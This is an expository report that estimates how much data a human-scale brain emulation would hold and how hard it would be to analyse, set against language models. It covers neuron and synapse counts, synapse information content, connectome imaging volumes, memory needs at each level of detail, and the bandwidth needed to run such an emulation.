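# Data volume and analysis cost of a human-scale brain emulation compared with frontier language models

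## Background: the quantities being compared

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal dynamics of a particular brain, and not only its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea, which is to scan one brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on suitable hardware, where it should behave essentially as the original did. No such model of a human brain exists. If one did, every simulated neuron (nerve cell) and every simulated synapse (the junction through which one neuron acts on another) would be stored in computer memory as numbers that anyone with access could read. We can calculate how many numbers there would be from some facts about brains, but it is harder to say whether anyone could make sense of them.

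The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it contrasts with "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom put the contrast formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain, meaning the full list of its relevant quantities at time t. The state develops by one rule, f, and produces behaviour O by another, g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here I is the input from the senses. A program simulates the brain if, from a similar starting state and with the same input, it produces the same output O within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its update rule also matches the brain's update rule f, apart from how the states are labelled. An exact match over time is unrealistic because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny initial differences grow large. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise.

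*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely give a plausible, made-up answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

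Work on emulating the human brain is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons in it, out of some 16,000 cells. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that a viable emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, some of the non-neuron cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model of any animal has all of these. The fruit fly comes closest to an emulation of a whole brain in a body. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no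 rules for changing its synapses, so it cannot form memories. Schons guesses that a first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s, but allows for a delay of 20 to 50 years.

Stanford University plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, which despite its name would be a simulation in the terms above. It is an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of brain imaging of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners used for this imaging pick up the combined effects of many neurons at once, so the model will contain no individual neurons or synapses to read, though it may predict brain activity well.

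### Why the amount of data matters

Interest in emulation comes partly from people who worry about AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible route to software that shares human values because it derives from human brains. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that people could screen an emulation for dangerous tendencies more easily than an AI built from scratch, since psychology and psychiatry already deal with human minds.

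Some also expect an emulated mind to be easier to inspect than an artificial one, because every part of it could be read. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-spike resolution. An emulation, by contrast, would hold every voltage in memory at every instant.

Being able to read every number in a system is not enough to understand it. Anyone who has the file for a language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, can print every number it contains or computes, but finding out what those numbers do still takes a lot of work. People disagree about whether emulations would be easier to inspect, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves allowed that one might know every component of a brain without seeing how the components produce intelligence. If an emulation holds far more numbers than a language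 model, and the methods for analyzing language models are already strained, complete access to the emulation might be of little practical use.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between signals it drifts back towards a resting value. If it climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons, and the voltage resets. Suppose the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and each incoming signal adds 6. Four signals in quick succession set off a spike, but not if they are spread over a second, because the effect of each leaks away before the next arrives. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest in use, describes neurons this way and tracks only one changing number for each, its voltage.

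A synapse's strength sets how much a spike in the sending neuron changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. In many models, the effect also depends on the synapse's recent use. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, for example, each spike uses a fraction of the resources remaining in the synapse's pool, which refills over time. If that fraction is half, the first spike releases 0.5 of a full pool, and a second spike immediately afterwards releases 0.25. After a quiet period, the pool is nearly full again. The amount left in the pool is a state variable, which is a number the simulation must store and update. The neuron's voltage is another.

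Spikes are much easier to write down. "Neuron 7 fired at step 4,210" is, for most purposes, a complete description of one.

### Parameters, tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "Unreadable" might become three tokens, "un", "read" and "able". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, adds up the products, and outputs a new list.

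The layer's own numbers are parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers that the layer computes are activations. Take a single output with two parameters, 0.5 and −1. If the incoming numbers for "read" are 4 and 1, the activation is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. If for "able" they are 2 and 3, it is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2. The activation changed from one token to the next and the parameters did not. (Real layers do more than this, but the division between fixed numbers and computed ones is the same.)

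### Reference figures and units

All the calculations for a human-scale emulation use 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses, an average of one spike per neuron per second, and 10,000 simulation steps per second. The neuron count is uncertain, and the synapse count is much more so. These counts imply an average of about 2,000 synapses per neuron.

Simulations that update everything at every step typically use steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At one spike per second, the average neuron is silent in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. Event-driven simulation therefore saves computation by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

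An emulation may need more detail than neurons and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules of the brain down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, participants settled around levels four to six. Level four is a network of spiking neurons whose synapses have changing states. Level five adds ion channels and currents, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. Each step down multiplies the number of state variables, though the number of neurons stays the same.

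A byte is eight bits and can hold any of 256 different values. A 32-bit number, the format Zanichelli and colleagues assume for state variables, takes four bytes. Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before it, and their report includes an example of each.

| Unit | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terabyte (TB) | 10^12 | Two hours of optical recording from living neurons: 0.5 to 2 TB |
| Petabyte (PB) | 10^15 | Microscope images of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain: over 1 PB |
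| Exabyte (EB) | 10^18 | Capacity of a very large commercial data centre: up to several EB |
| Zettabyte (ZB) | 10^21 | All the digital storage in the world in 2025: about 16 ZB |

### Four quantities, counted on ten neurons

"The data in a brain" can mean at least four things that differ enormously in size. A toy network of 10 neurons, each with 10 outgoing synapses (100 in all), is small enough to count by hand.

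The fixed structure is everything that doesn't change while the network runs: which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and the constants of each cell. In the formal definition it is part of the rule f. Each synapse needs 1 byte for the sending neuron, 1 byte for the receiving neuron and 4 bytes for the strength, so the 100 synapses take 600 bytes. Each of the ten neurons also has a threshold and a leak rate, at 4 bytes each, which adds 80 bytes for a total of 680. At human scale, identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, in practice five bytes, so each address takes more space than the connection strength. The microscope images used to trace the wiring are far larger than the wiring diagram, but they are data for building an emulation and not part of its fixed structure.

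The running state, x(t), is the set of all state variables at time t, and a snapshot is a copy of it at one instant. Each toy neuron has one state variable, its voltage. Each synapse has two, its remaining resources and the current still flowing from its last spike. At 4 bytes per variable, the neurons take 40 bytes and the synapses 800, so a snapshot takes 840 bytes. The simulation overwrites these bytes at every step, so the memory it needs does not grow with the length of the run.

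If learning changes the strengths of the synapses, 400 of the 680 "fixed" bytes become part of the running state. Zanichelli and colleagues leave these changes out of their hardware estimates and say that the resulting emulations could form no new memories.

The activity stream is the record of what the neurons do over time. The toy network fires ten spikes per second, and each takes 3 bytes to record, one for the neuron and two for the time step, so the smallest stream is 30 bytes per second. Saving every snapshot instead would take 840 × 10,000 bytes, or 8.4 million bytes per second, which is 280,000 times as much. In principle, a computer can use one snapshot, the fixed structure, the sensory input and the list of spikes to work out the voltage of any neuron or the resources of any synapse at any later moment. If the model includes random noise, the computer needs a record of that too.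 Keeping only the spikes therefore saves storage, but recovering the other values takes more computing.

The last quantity is the computing and labour needed to analyse all this, which has no byte count of its own because it depends on the question. Checking which pairs of neurons tend to fire together means checking 45 pairs for ten neurons. If larger groups might matter too, there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more. With twenty neurons there are 190 pairs and over a million groups, although the activity data has only doubled. Zanichelli and colleagues note that many current methods for analysing brain recordings scale with the square of the number of neurons, and they expect that populations of millions to billions would need fundamentally new algorithms. Even then, a person or some trusted substitute must decide what a pattern stands for and check the answer.

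### Synapses against parameters

Comparing a brain's synapses with a language model's parameters is a reasonable first comparison, because both describe how strongly one unit acts on another and each makes up most of the fixed description of its system. But the toy network already shows a problem with this comparison.

A layer with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 parameters, so by this measure it is the same size as the network of 100 synapses. The parameters take 400 bytes at 4 bytes each. They need no stored addresses, because a parameter's position in the ten-by-ten grid determines which input and output it connects. The layer also computes ten activations, or 40 bytes, for each token. The network needs 680 bytes for its structure and another 840 bytes for its running state.

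Whether the stored values change matters more than their size. The layer's 400 bytes are the same after the model processes a million tokens, so researchers can study one copy of the parameters for years and get whatever else they need by running text through it. A synapse's resources rise and fall within seconds, and in a brain that learns, its strength also changes, so a description made on Monday may be partly out of date by Tuesday. Researchers can stop an emulation, copy its state, and run the copy repeatedly from the same instant, which they can't do with a living brain. This is only a partial remedy, because what they learn may hold only near that instant.

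People also use "parameter" to mean different things. Schons uses it for the adjustable numbers in a model neuron's equations, and estimates that a fairly simple neuron has 100 to 10,000 of them. Two people could count the parameters of the same brain in good faith and get totals that differ by a factor of 100.

Activity is also hard to compare, because spikes are counted per second and activations per token. Nothing in either system determines how many tokens should correspond to one second of brain activity.

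## Anatomical counts of neurons and synapses

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from an experiment on four brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that earlier estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. By about 1991 the standard figure was 100 billion, apparently without anyone having measured it. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists in 2007. Most thought the number was already known, but none could name an original source for it.

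### Dissolving brains to count neurons

Neurons are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so extrapolating from microscope counts at a few spots can produce large errors. The isotropic fractionator, a method that Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005, avoids this problem by making the density uniform before counting. Researchers cut a preserved brain into large regions and grind each one in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, count the nuclei in a few tiny drops, and scale the count to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. To identify the neurons, they add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein that most neurons have in their nuclei. If a drop containing a millionth of the liquid holds 1,000 nuclei, half of them with NeuN, the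 estimate for the region is a billion cells, including 500 million neurons.

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) estimated the number of neurons in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The average was 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion and a range of 78.8 to 95.4 billion. Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. It has 69 billion of them, or 80% of the total, in 10% of the brain's mass, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. Herculano-Houzel gives 16 billion for the cerebral cortex, the part people usually associate with thought, which makes up 82% of the mass. The rest of the brain has fewer than a billion.

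Goriely, a mathematician, accepts the measurements but objects to the confidence with which people repeat the average. With so few brains, the average of the sample may be well off the average for all men. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true average is

sample average ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a factor that grows as samples shrink (3.18 for four brains). That gives 86.1 ± 13, or anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

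Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of only 67 billion neurons. Goriely's interval for that study is 61 to 73 billion, so the two intervals barely touch. The women's brains were lighter than the men's. Scaling their average to the men's brain weight would give 79 billion, but there isn't much basis for this because heavier brains did not have more neurons among the five women. Age or unnoticed differences in how the two experiments were run could also explain the lower count. NeuN is also an imperfect marker because some types of neuron lack it.

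In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the figure, stressing how hard it is to work with human brains after death, but recommended caution in using such estimates. Other methods have not settled the number. Herculano-Houzel cites counts from tissue sections that would put 101 billion neurons in the cerebellum alone and more than 120 billion in the whole brain. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others.

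This dispute hardly affects the size of an emulation, which depends far more on the number of synapses. Giving each neuron a unique number takes 36 bits if there are 61 billion neurons and 37 bits if there are 99 billion.

### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

Synapses have to be found in images because they have no nuclei and dissolving the tissue would destroy them. The images usually come from an electron microscope, which can show details a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Researchers slice the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph every section, and stack the pictures into a three-dimensional volume. Software then traces each cell from section to section and marks the synapses.

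The two largest maps made this way each cover about a cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a slab of human temporal cortex, 170 micrometres thick, that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy. The MICrONS consortium (2025) mapped a block of mouse visual cortex spanning all six layers. The consortium had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, so it has both the wiring and the activity of many cells. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

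| | Human temporal cortex | Mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |
| Neurons | about 16,000 | about 120,000 |
| Synapses found by software | 150 million | 523 million |
| Images | 1.4 PB | over 1 PB |
| Checked by people | 104 cells (0.7%) | over 1,700 axons (under 2%) |

The last row is low because tracing leaves little room for error. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes to other cells, can be as thin as 50 nanometres. Following one for a millimetre, at 20 nanometres per section, requires identifying it correctly in 50,000 consecutive images. Tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people must find and fix these mistakes, which is called proofreading. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. In the mouse volume, proofreading the nearby branches of one difficult axon takes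 about 40 hours.

Proofreading 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 300 billion hours, a full working year for 150 million people. Automation is quickly reducing the time needed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system, PATHFINDER, that made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the same gain held for a whole human brain, proofreading would still occupy 1.8 million people for a year.

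These mistakes probably affect the wiring more than the count of 150 million synapses. When the software joins two axons by accident, it still finds their synapses but assigns them to the wrong neuron.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

Researchers usually estimate the total by counting synapses in small samples, calculating their density, and multiplying by the volume of the region. The human sample has about 143 million synapses per cubic millimetre. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would have 171 trillion synapses at that density and 628 trillion at the density of the mouse sample.

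The first result almost exactly matches the reference figure, partly by luck. The calculation treats the whole brain as if it were temporal cortex from one epilepsy patient. But much of the brain is white matter, which is mostly long-distance axons with few synapses, and the cerebellum is built quite differently from the cortex.

A more careful version samples many places in one region and extrapolates only to that region. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the 2001 estimate by Tang and colleagues as the most precise for the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. That estimate is 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. For the whole brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give only a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

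Much of that tenfold spread can come from another method, which multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. At 10,000 synapses each, a common round number, the brain's 86 billion neurons would have 860 trillion synapses. Ten thousand is about right for the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons and 164 trillion synapses, or about 10,250 per neuron. It is far too high for the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny granule cells with few connections. Yamazaki and colleagues used anatomical data to build a simulated human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. Applying the cortical average to the whole brain therefore overestimates the total number of synapses by a factor of about five.

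The phrase "synapses per neuron" is also ambiguous, because every synapse connects two neurons and can be counted at one or both. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024), which estimates the storage needed to describe every human synapse, multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and halves the result to avoid counting each synapse twice. This is correct if the figure for each neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but if it includes only incoming ones, halving undercounts the total by half.

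The number of synapses per neuron is also uncertain, so it would be rash to scale up from a mouse to a human. Dividing synapses by neurons gives about 9,400 per neuron in the human sample and 4,400 in the mouse, but this method is crude because many synapses in a small block belong to neurons whose cell bodies lie outside it. Wildenberg and colleagues, however, compared individual neurons directly and found that those in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synapses than those in mice.

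The reference figure of 170 trillion synapses is roughly the sum of Tang's estimate of 164 trillion for the neocortex and 5.4 trillion from the simulated cerebellum. This leaves almost nothing for the rest of the brain, but the rest has fewer than a billion neurons. Even at 10,000 synapses each, they would add less than 10 trillion, which is well within the error on the neocortex estimate. The evidence favours a total in the low hundreds of trillions, and a total near 10^15 would require the neocortex estimate to be several times too low. The average of 2,000 synapses per neuron is adequate for calculating totals, but it isn't typical of either cortical neurons or granule cells.

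### How much a synapse's size can encode

Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so an image of a synapse gives some idea of its strength. The number of bits needed to record that strength depends on how precisely the brain sets it. If the brain can only make synapses roughly small, medium or large, storing more precise sizes wastes space.

Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, measured how much random error there is in the size of synapses. In electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they looked for places where one axon formed two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same spikes arriving from the axon and the same activity in the receiving neuron. If activity sets their size, they should be the same size, and any difference between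 them is random error.

The members of each pair differed in size by only about 8%, while sizes across the whole sample varied about sixtyfold. From this range and error, the researchers calculated that there are at least 26 reliably distinguishable sizes. Specifying one of 26 equally likely sizes takes log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

Some later papers misreport this as 4.7 *states* per synapse. Since log₂(4.7) is about 2.2, the slip cuts the information by more than half.

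The 4.7 bits assume that all 26 sizes are equally common. If most synapses were the same size, learning the size of one would tell you very little. Samavat and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, allowed for this by using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of synapses in size group i. They found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes in the same part of the hippocampus, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. The upper value is very close to log₂(24), the maximum for 24 sizes, so the synapses were spread fairly evenly across the groups.

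The two analyses agree well, but both concern one small part of a rat's brain. Nobody knows whether synapses in the human cortex or cerebellum are as precise. Size is also only a proxy for strength, and it doesn't capture other properties, such as which receptor proteins the synapse has.

### The size of the wiring diagram

At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 170 trillion synapses come to

170 × 10^12 × 4.7 / 8 ≈ 100 × 10^12 bytes, or 100 TB.

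Using Samavat's lower value of 4.1 bits gives 87 TB. Either dataset would fit on a few dozen ordinary hard drives, but it would be useless for emulating a brain because it contains only the synapses' strengths, not which neurons they connect.

The addresses take much more space than the synapse's strength. Identifying the sending and receiving neurons takes 37 bits each, or 74 bits per synapse, and adding the strength brings this to about 79 bits. Another 20 or so could record the synapse's rough position on the receiving neuron, its type, and how long a spike takes to arrive. At about 100 bits per synapse, the total is 170 × 10^12 × 100 / 8 bytes, or about 2.1 PB.

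| What is stored for each synapse | Bits | Total for 170 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, at the precision measured in rats | 4.7 | 0.1 PB |
| Strength, as an ordinary 32-bit number | 32 | 0.7 PB |
| Receiving neuron and strength, grouped by sending neuron | about 42 | 0.9 PB |
| Both neurons, strength and a few other properties | about 100 | 2.1 PB |

In the third row, the file lists all of neuron 1's outgoing synapses, then all of neuron 2's, and so on, so it doesn't need to repeat the sender's address for each synapse. Other schemes could save more space. Two neurons are often connected by several synapses, sometimes 60 or more, which could share one address entry. Many connections are also local, so a short offset ("400 neurons further along") could replace a full address.

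The uncertainty in the number of synapses is larger than any of these savings. At 100 bits each, 10^14 synapses would take 1.25 PB and 10^15 would take 12.5 PB. A reasonable estimate for the wiring diagram is one to a few petabytes, and a data centre can easily hold even the high figure. The running state needs additional storage, and with detailed synapse models it can take as much space as the wiring diagram.

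### The images are about a million times larger

People sometimes quote a much larger figure for the data in a brain, in zettabytes, which refers to microscope images of the brain. Resolving synapses requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 10 nanometres, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, or 1.2 zettavoxels.

Zanichelli and colleagues assume two bytes per voxel, which gives 2.4 ZB, about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. The online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives 1 to 1.4 ZB, which matches one byte per voxel. As a check, the human sample produced 1.4 PB for 1.05 cubic millimetres, which scales up to 1.6 ZB for a whole brain. Because resolution applies in all three dimensions, using 25-nanometre voxels reduces the 2.4 ZB estimate by a factor of nearly 16, to about 150 EB, but the thinnest axons are then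 only two voxels wide.

Li and colleagues (2024) compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would reduce 2.4 ZB to about 19 EB. If the scan took a year, this would lower the data rate from 600 terabits per second to about 5. Google has reported data centre networks that carry 13,000 terabits per second, so moving the data would not be the main obstacle.

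Electron microscope images show shapes but very little chemistry. Other methods can label particular proteins with coloured dyes, which would help show what each synapse does, but every colour adds another full set of images. A 30-colour scan would take up 72 ZB before compression, more than four times the storage that existed in 2025.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the final storage for a human connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring, would be between 1 PB and 100 EB depending on compression, plus two to three times as much for backups. The top of this range is easy to reach by compressing the 2.4 ZB of images about 24-fold. The bottom would require compressing them 2.4 million-fold, far beyond any known method. But the wiring diagram is itself about 1 PB, so the low estimate makes sense if one keeps the diagram and discards the images.

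At 100 bits each, the human sample's 150 million synapses would fit in 1.9 GB. The images they came from take up about 750,000 times as much space. Nearly all of that data describes the exact outlines of cell membranes, the insides of cells, and noise, and could be discarded.

The images are needed to build an emulation but not to run or inspect it, though someone who suspected a tracing error might go back to them. Early projects would probably keep the images anyway, because nobody yet knows which biological details matter and the same brain can't be sliced again.

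## Calculated memory needs and the largest simulations

A wiring diagram of a few petabytes can be stored on disks, but the processors running an emulation must also be able to access its current state thousands of times a second. That requires memory, which is faster than disk storage and much more expensive. Since no emulation exists to measure, researchers estimate the size of its state by choosing a level of detail, counting the items a model would have to track at that level, and multiplying by the number of bytes each item takes.

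### Storage at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated memory needs for nine of their eleven levels of detail, leaving out the coarsest (functional modules) and the finest (quantum interactions).

| Level | Items to track | Number | Bytes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain regions | Connections between regions | 10^7 | 3 | 30 MB |
| 3. Groups of neurons | Connections between groups | 10^13 | 5 | 50 TB |
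| 4. Spiking neurons | Synapses | 10^15 | 8 | 8 PB |
| 5. Electrical detail | Voltages, currents and channel states | 10^16 | 1 | 10 PB |
| 6. Cell chemistry | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 1 | 1 EB |
| 7. Proteins | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^19 | 1 | 10 EB |
| 8. Protein states | Forms each protein can take | 10^20 | 1 | 100 EB |
| 9. Protein locations | Positions within the cell | 10^21 | 1 | 1 ZB |
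| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule | 10^25 | 31 | 310,000 ZB |

At level four, each synapse takes eight bytes, four for its connection and one for each of four state variables. A plain neuron address would need five bytes instead of four, but the number of synapses affects the total more. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 synapses, which gives 8 PB. That is about six times the reference figure of 170 trillion, which would reduce the total to 1.4 PB.

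Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimate for level five is barely larger than for level four, although level five includes much more biology. Models at this level divide each neuron into compartments, pieces small enough to treat as having a single voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about one compartment per synapse, with ten variables in each, but they store each variable in one byte, which is coarse for a voltage that changes by tiny amounts 10,000 times a second. With 32-bit numbers, level five would take 40 PB, or 6.8 PB with the reference number of synapses.

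Memory needs rise sharply at level six, where the model has ten times as many compartments and tracks a hundred chemicals in each. Levels four to six, the range that most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured, would need 8 PB to 1 EB. El Capitan, one of the largest supercomputers, has 5.4 PB of memory according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Level four would need about 1.5 times that much, and level six about 185 times.

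Whether the less detailed levels are enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Engineers can predict what a program will do without tracking the currents in the computer's transistors, because the logic doesn't depend on small differences in those currents. Similarly, if the chemistry inside a synapse affects the rest of the brain only through a few simple quantities, an emulation can keep those quantities and drop the chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no scale separation at any level, emulation is infeasible.

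They were too optimistic about the cost of memory. They projected that by 2019, $1 million would buy enough memory for levels four and five. Supercomputers of El Capitan's class typically cost about $600 million, though that price includes the processors.

### An error in a widely quoted range

Zanichelli and colleagues quote a much wider range from the 2008 report, from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The upper figure is 1.4 million zettabytes, over four times what Sandberg and Bostrom calculated for tracking every molecule in the brain. Yet the entry it comes from describes only a compartment model, with 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments in each, and 14 bytes per compartment (four for variables and ten for constants). That gives

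10^11 × 10^4 × 14 × 8 = 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 PB.

The digits match and the exponent doesn't, so 10^28 is almost certainly a misprint for 10^17.

The lower figure, a 1995 estimate by Eugene Leitl, is also inconsistent with its own assumptions. Leitl assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, a 34-bit address, and eight bits each for the synapse's state, strength and delay. At 58 bits per synapse, this is about 6 × 10^14 bits, roughly a tenth of the figure in the report. Correcting both ends gives a range of 0.07 to 14 PB, which spans a factor of about 200 instead of the original two trillion.

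Both figures come from a table of other people's estimates, which were often of different things. Thomas Landauer estimated 1.5 billion bits, or about 190 MB, from experiments on how much people remember. That might be a fair estimate of what a person could recall, but it is too little data to run a brain emulation. Wang and colleagues counted possible relations between neurons and got 10^8432 bits, which Sandberg and Bostrom point out is far more than physics allows an object the size of a brain to hold. The table of levels is a better guide to the uncertainty, because each row shows what the bytes are for.

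### State variables in two model brains

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated requirements for two specific models, one simple and one moderately detailed.

The simple model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have one state variable each, the voltage. Its synapses are a little more realistic than a fixed jump in voltage. When a spike arrives, the current through the synapse rises and then fades, following a curve known as an alpha function:

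I(t) = w × (t/τ) × e^(1 − t/τ)

Here w is the strength of the synapse, t is the time since the spike, and τ is the time the current takes to peak. If w is 1 and τ is 2 milliseconds, the current starts at 0, reaches 1 after 2 milliseconds, and falls to 0.2 after 8 milliseconds. A program needs two numbers to follow this curve step by step: the current and a second value that feeds it.

Currents of this kind add together, so if all the synapses on a neuron have the same τ, the program can store one running total for the neuron instead of a separate value for each synapse. With separate totals for the synapses that raise the voltage and those that lower it, each neuron needs five numbers in all, or 20 bytes. The changing state of 86 billion such neurons then takes only 1.7 TB, and nearly all the rest of the memory holds fixed structure.

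The detailed model uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which represent the flow of charged atoms through channels in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The remaining terms are the flows of sodium and potassium and a general leak. For each flow, g is the maximum conductance and E is the voltage at which the flow stops. The numbers m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels have opened. V, m, h and n change over time, so they are state variables, and everything else except the input is a constant. Zanichelli and colleagues give each neuron five compartments, which makes 20 state variables, or 80 bytes per neuron and 6.9 TB for the whole brain.

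The synapses in the detailed model follow the Tsodyks–Markram scheme, in which spikes deplete a pool of resources. The full version has three state variables: the resources left in the pool, the fraction that the next spike will use, and the current. The fraction can change because some synapses become briefly more effective when spikes arrive in quick succession. The simple model's shortcut doesn't work here because each synapse in a particular person's brain would recover at its own rate, so the program would have to track each one separately.

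Neither model includes long-term learning, glia (the brain's non-neuron cells), or neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how groups of neurons respond. Neuromodulators might not need much memory. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest dividing the brain into small cubes and storing the chemical concentrations in each. They say there would be 1.4 × 10^18 cubes 10 micrometres wide, but their formula gives 1.4 × 10^12. With the lower count, storing 20 concentrations per cube at four bytes each would take about 0.1 PB. The memory needed for glia is harder to estimate because researchers don't agree on which glial functions a model would need to include.

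### The size of a snapshot

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the detailed model to estimate the cost of running an emulation. The author reports using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the rough calculations and the writing. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the arithmetic. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand and is mostly correct, but several of the assumptions are guesses.

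The post allows 16 bytes per synapse:

170 × 10^12 × 16 = 2.7 × 10^15 bytes, or 2.7 PB.

Sixteen bytes hold four 32-bit numbers, which are the three state variables and the address of a neuron. The neurons add only 7 TB, about a quarter of one percent of the total. A strict snapshot would leave out the address, since it doesn't change, and would take 2.0 PB. The processors also need access to the strength of the synapse, which the 16 bytes don't include. Adding it to the 16 bytes brings the total to 3.4 PB.

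Simulating long-term learning requires more variables for each synapse. Some learning rules strengthen a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, so the simulation must store a fading trace of recent spikes. Others depend on the calcium concentration near the synapse, or on a marker for whether a recent change should become permanent. The author assumes these variables would double the memory per synapse to 32 bytes, bringing the total to 5.4 PB (rounded to 5 PB in the post), almost exactly the memory of El Capitan.

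These totals are much more sensitive to detail in the synapses than in the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments. Giving every neuron 300, with four variables in each, would add only 0.4 PB. But some published models of synaptic chemistry include more than 30 substances, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Storing thirty 32-bit variables for each synapse would take 20 PB. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a handful of variables would probably cover most of what synapses do, and the estimates of 3 to 5 PB depend on that being true.

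### Moving the data

Storing the state is only part of the problem, because the processors also have to read it and change it. If the program updates every synapse at every step, it must fetch

170 × 10^12 × 16 × 10,000 = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second, or 27 EB/s.

Writing the new values back would nearly double this. Saving the complete state at every step for later study would mean recording data at about the same rate.

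Nvidia's H100 AI chip can read about 3 TB/s from its own memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the detailed model to xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 100,000 H100s. Together, the chips could read 0.3 EB/s, so an emulation that updated everything would run at least 90 times slower than a real brain, however quickly the chips could do the arithmetic.

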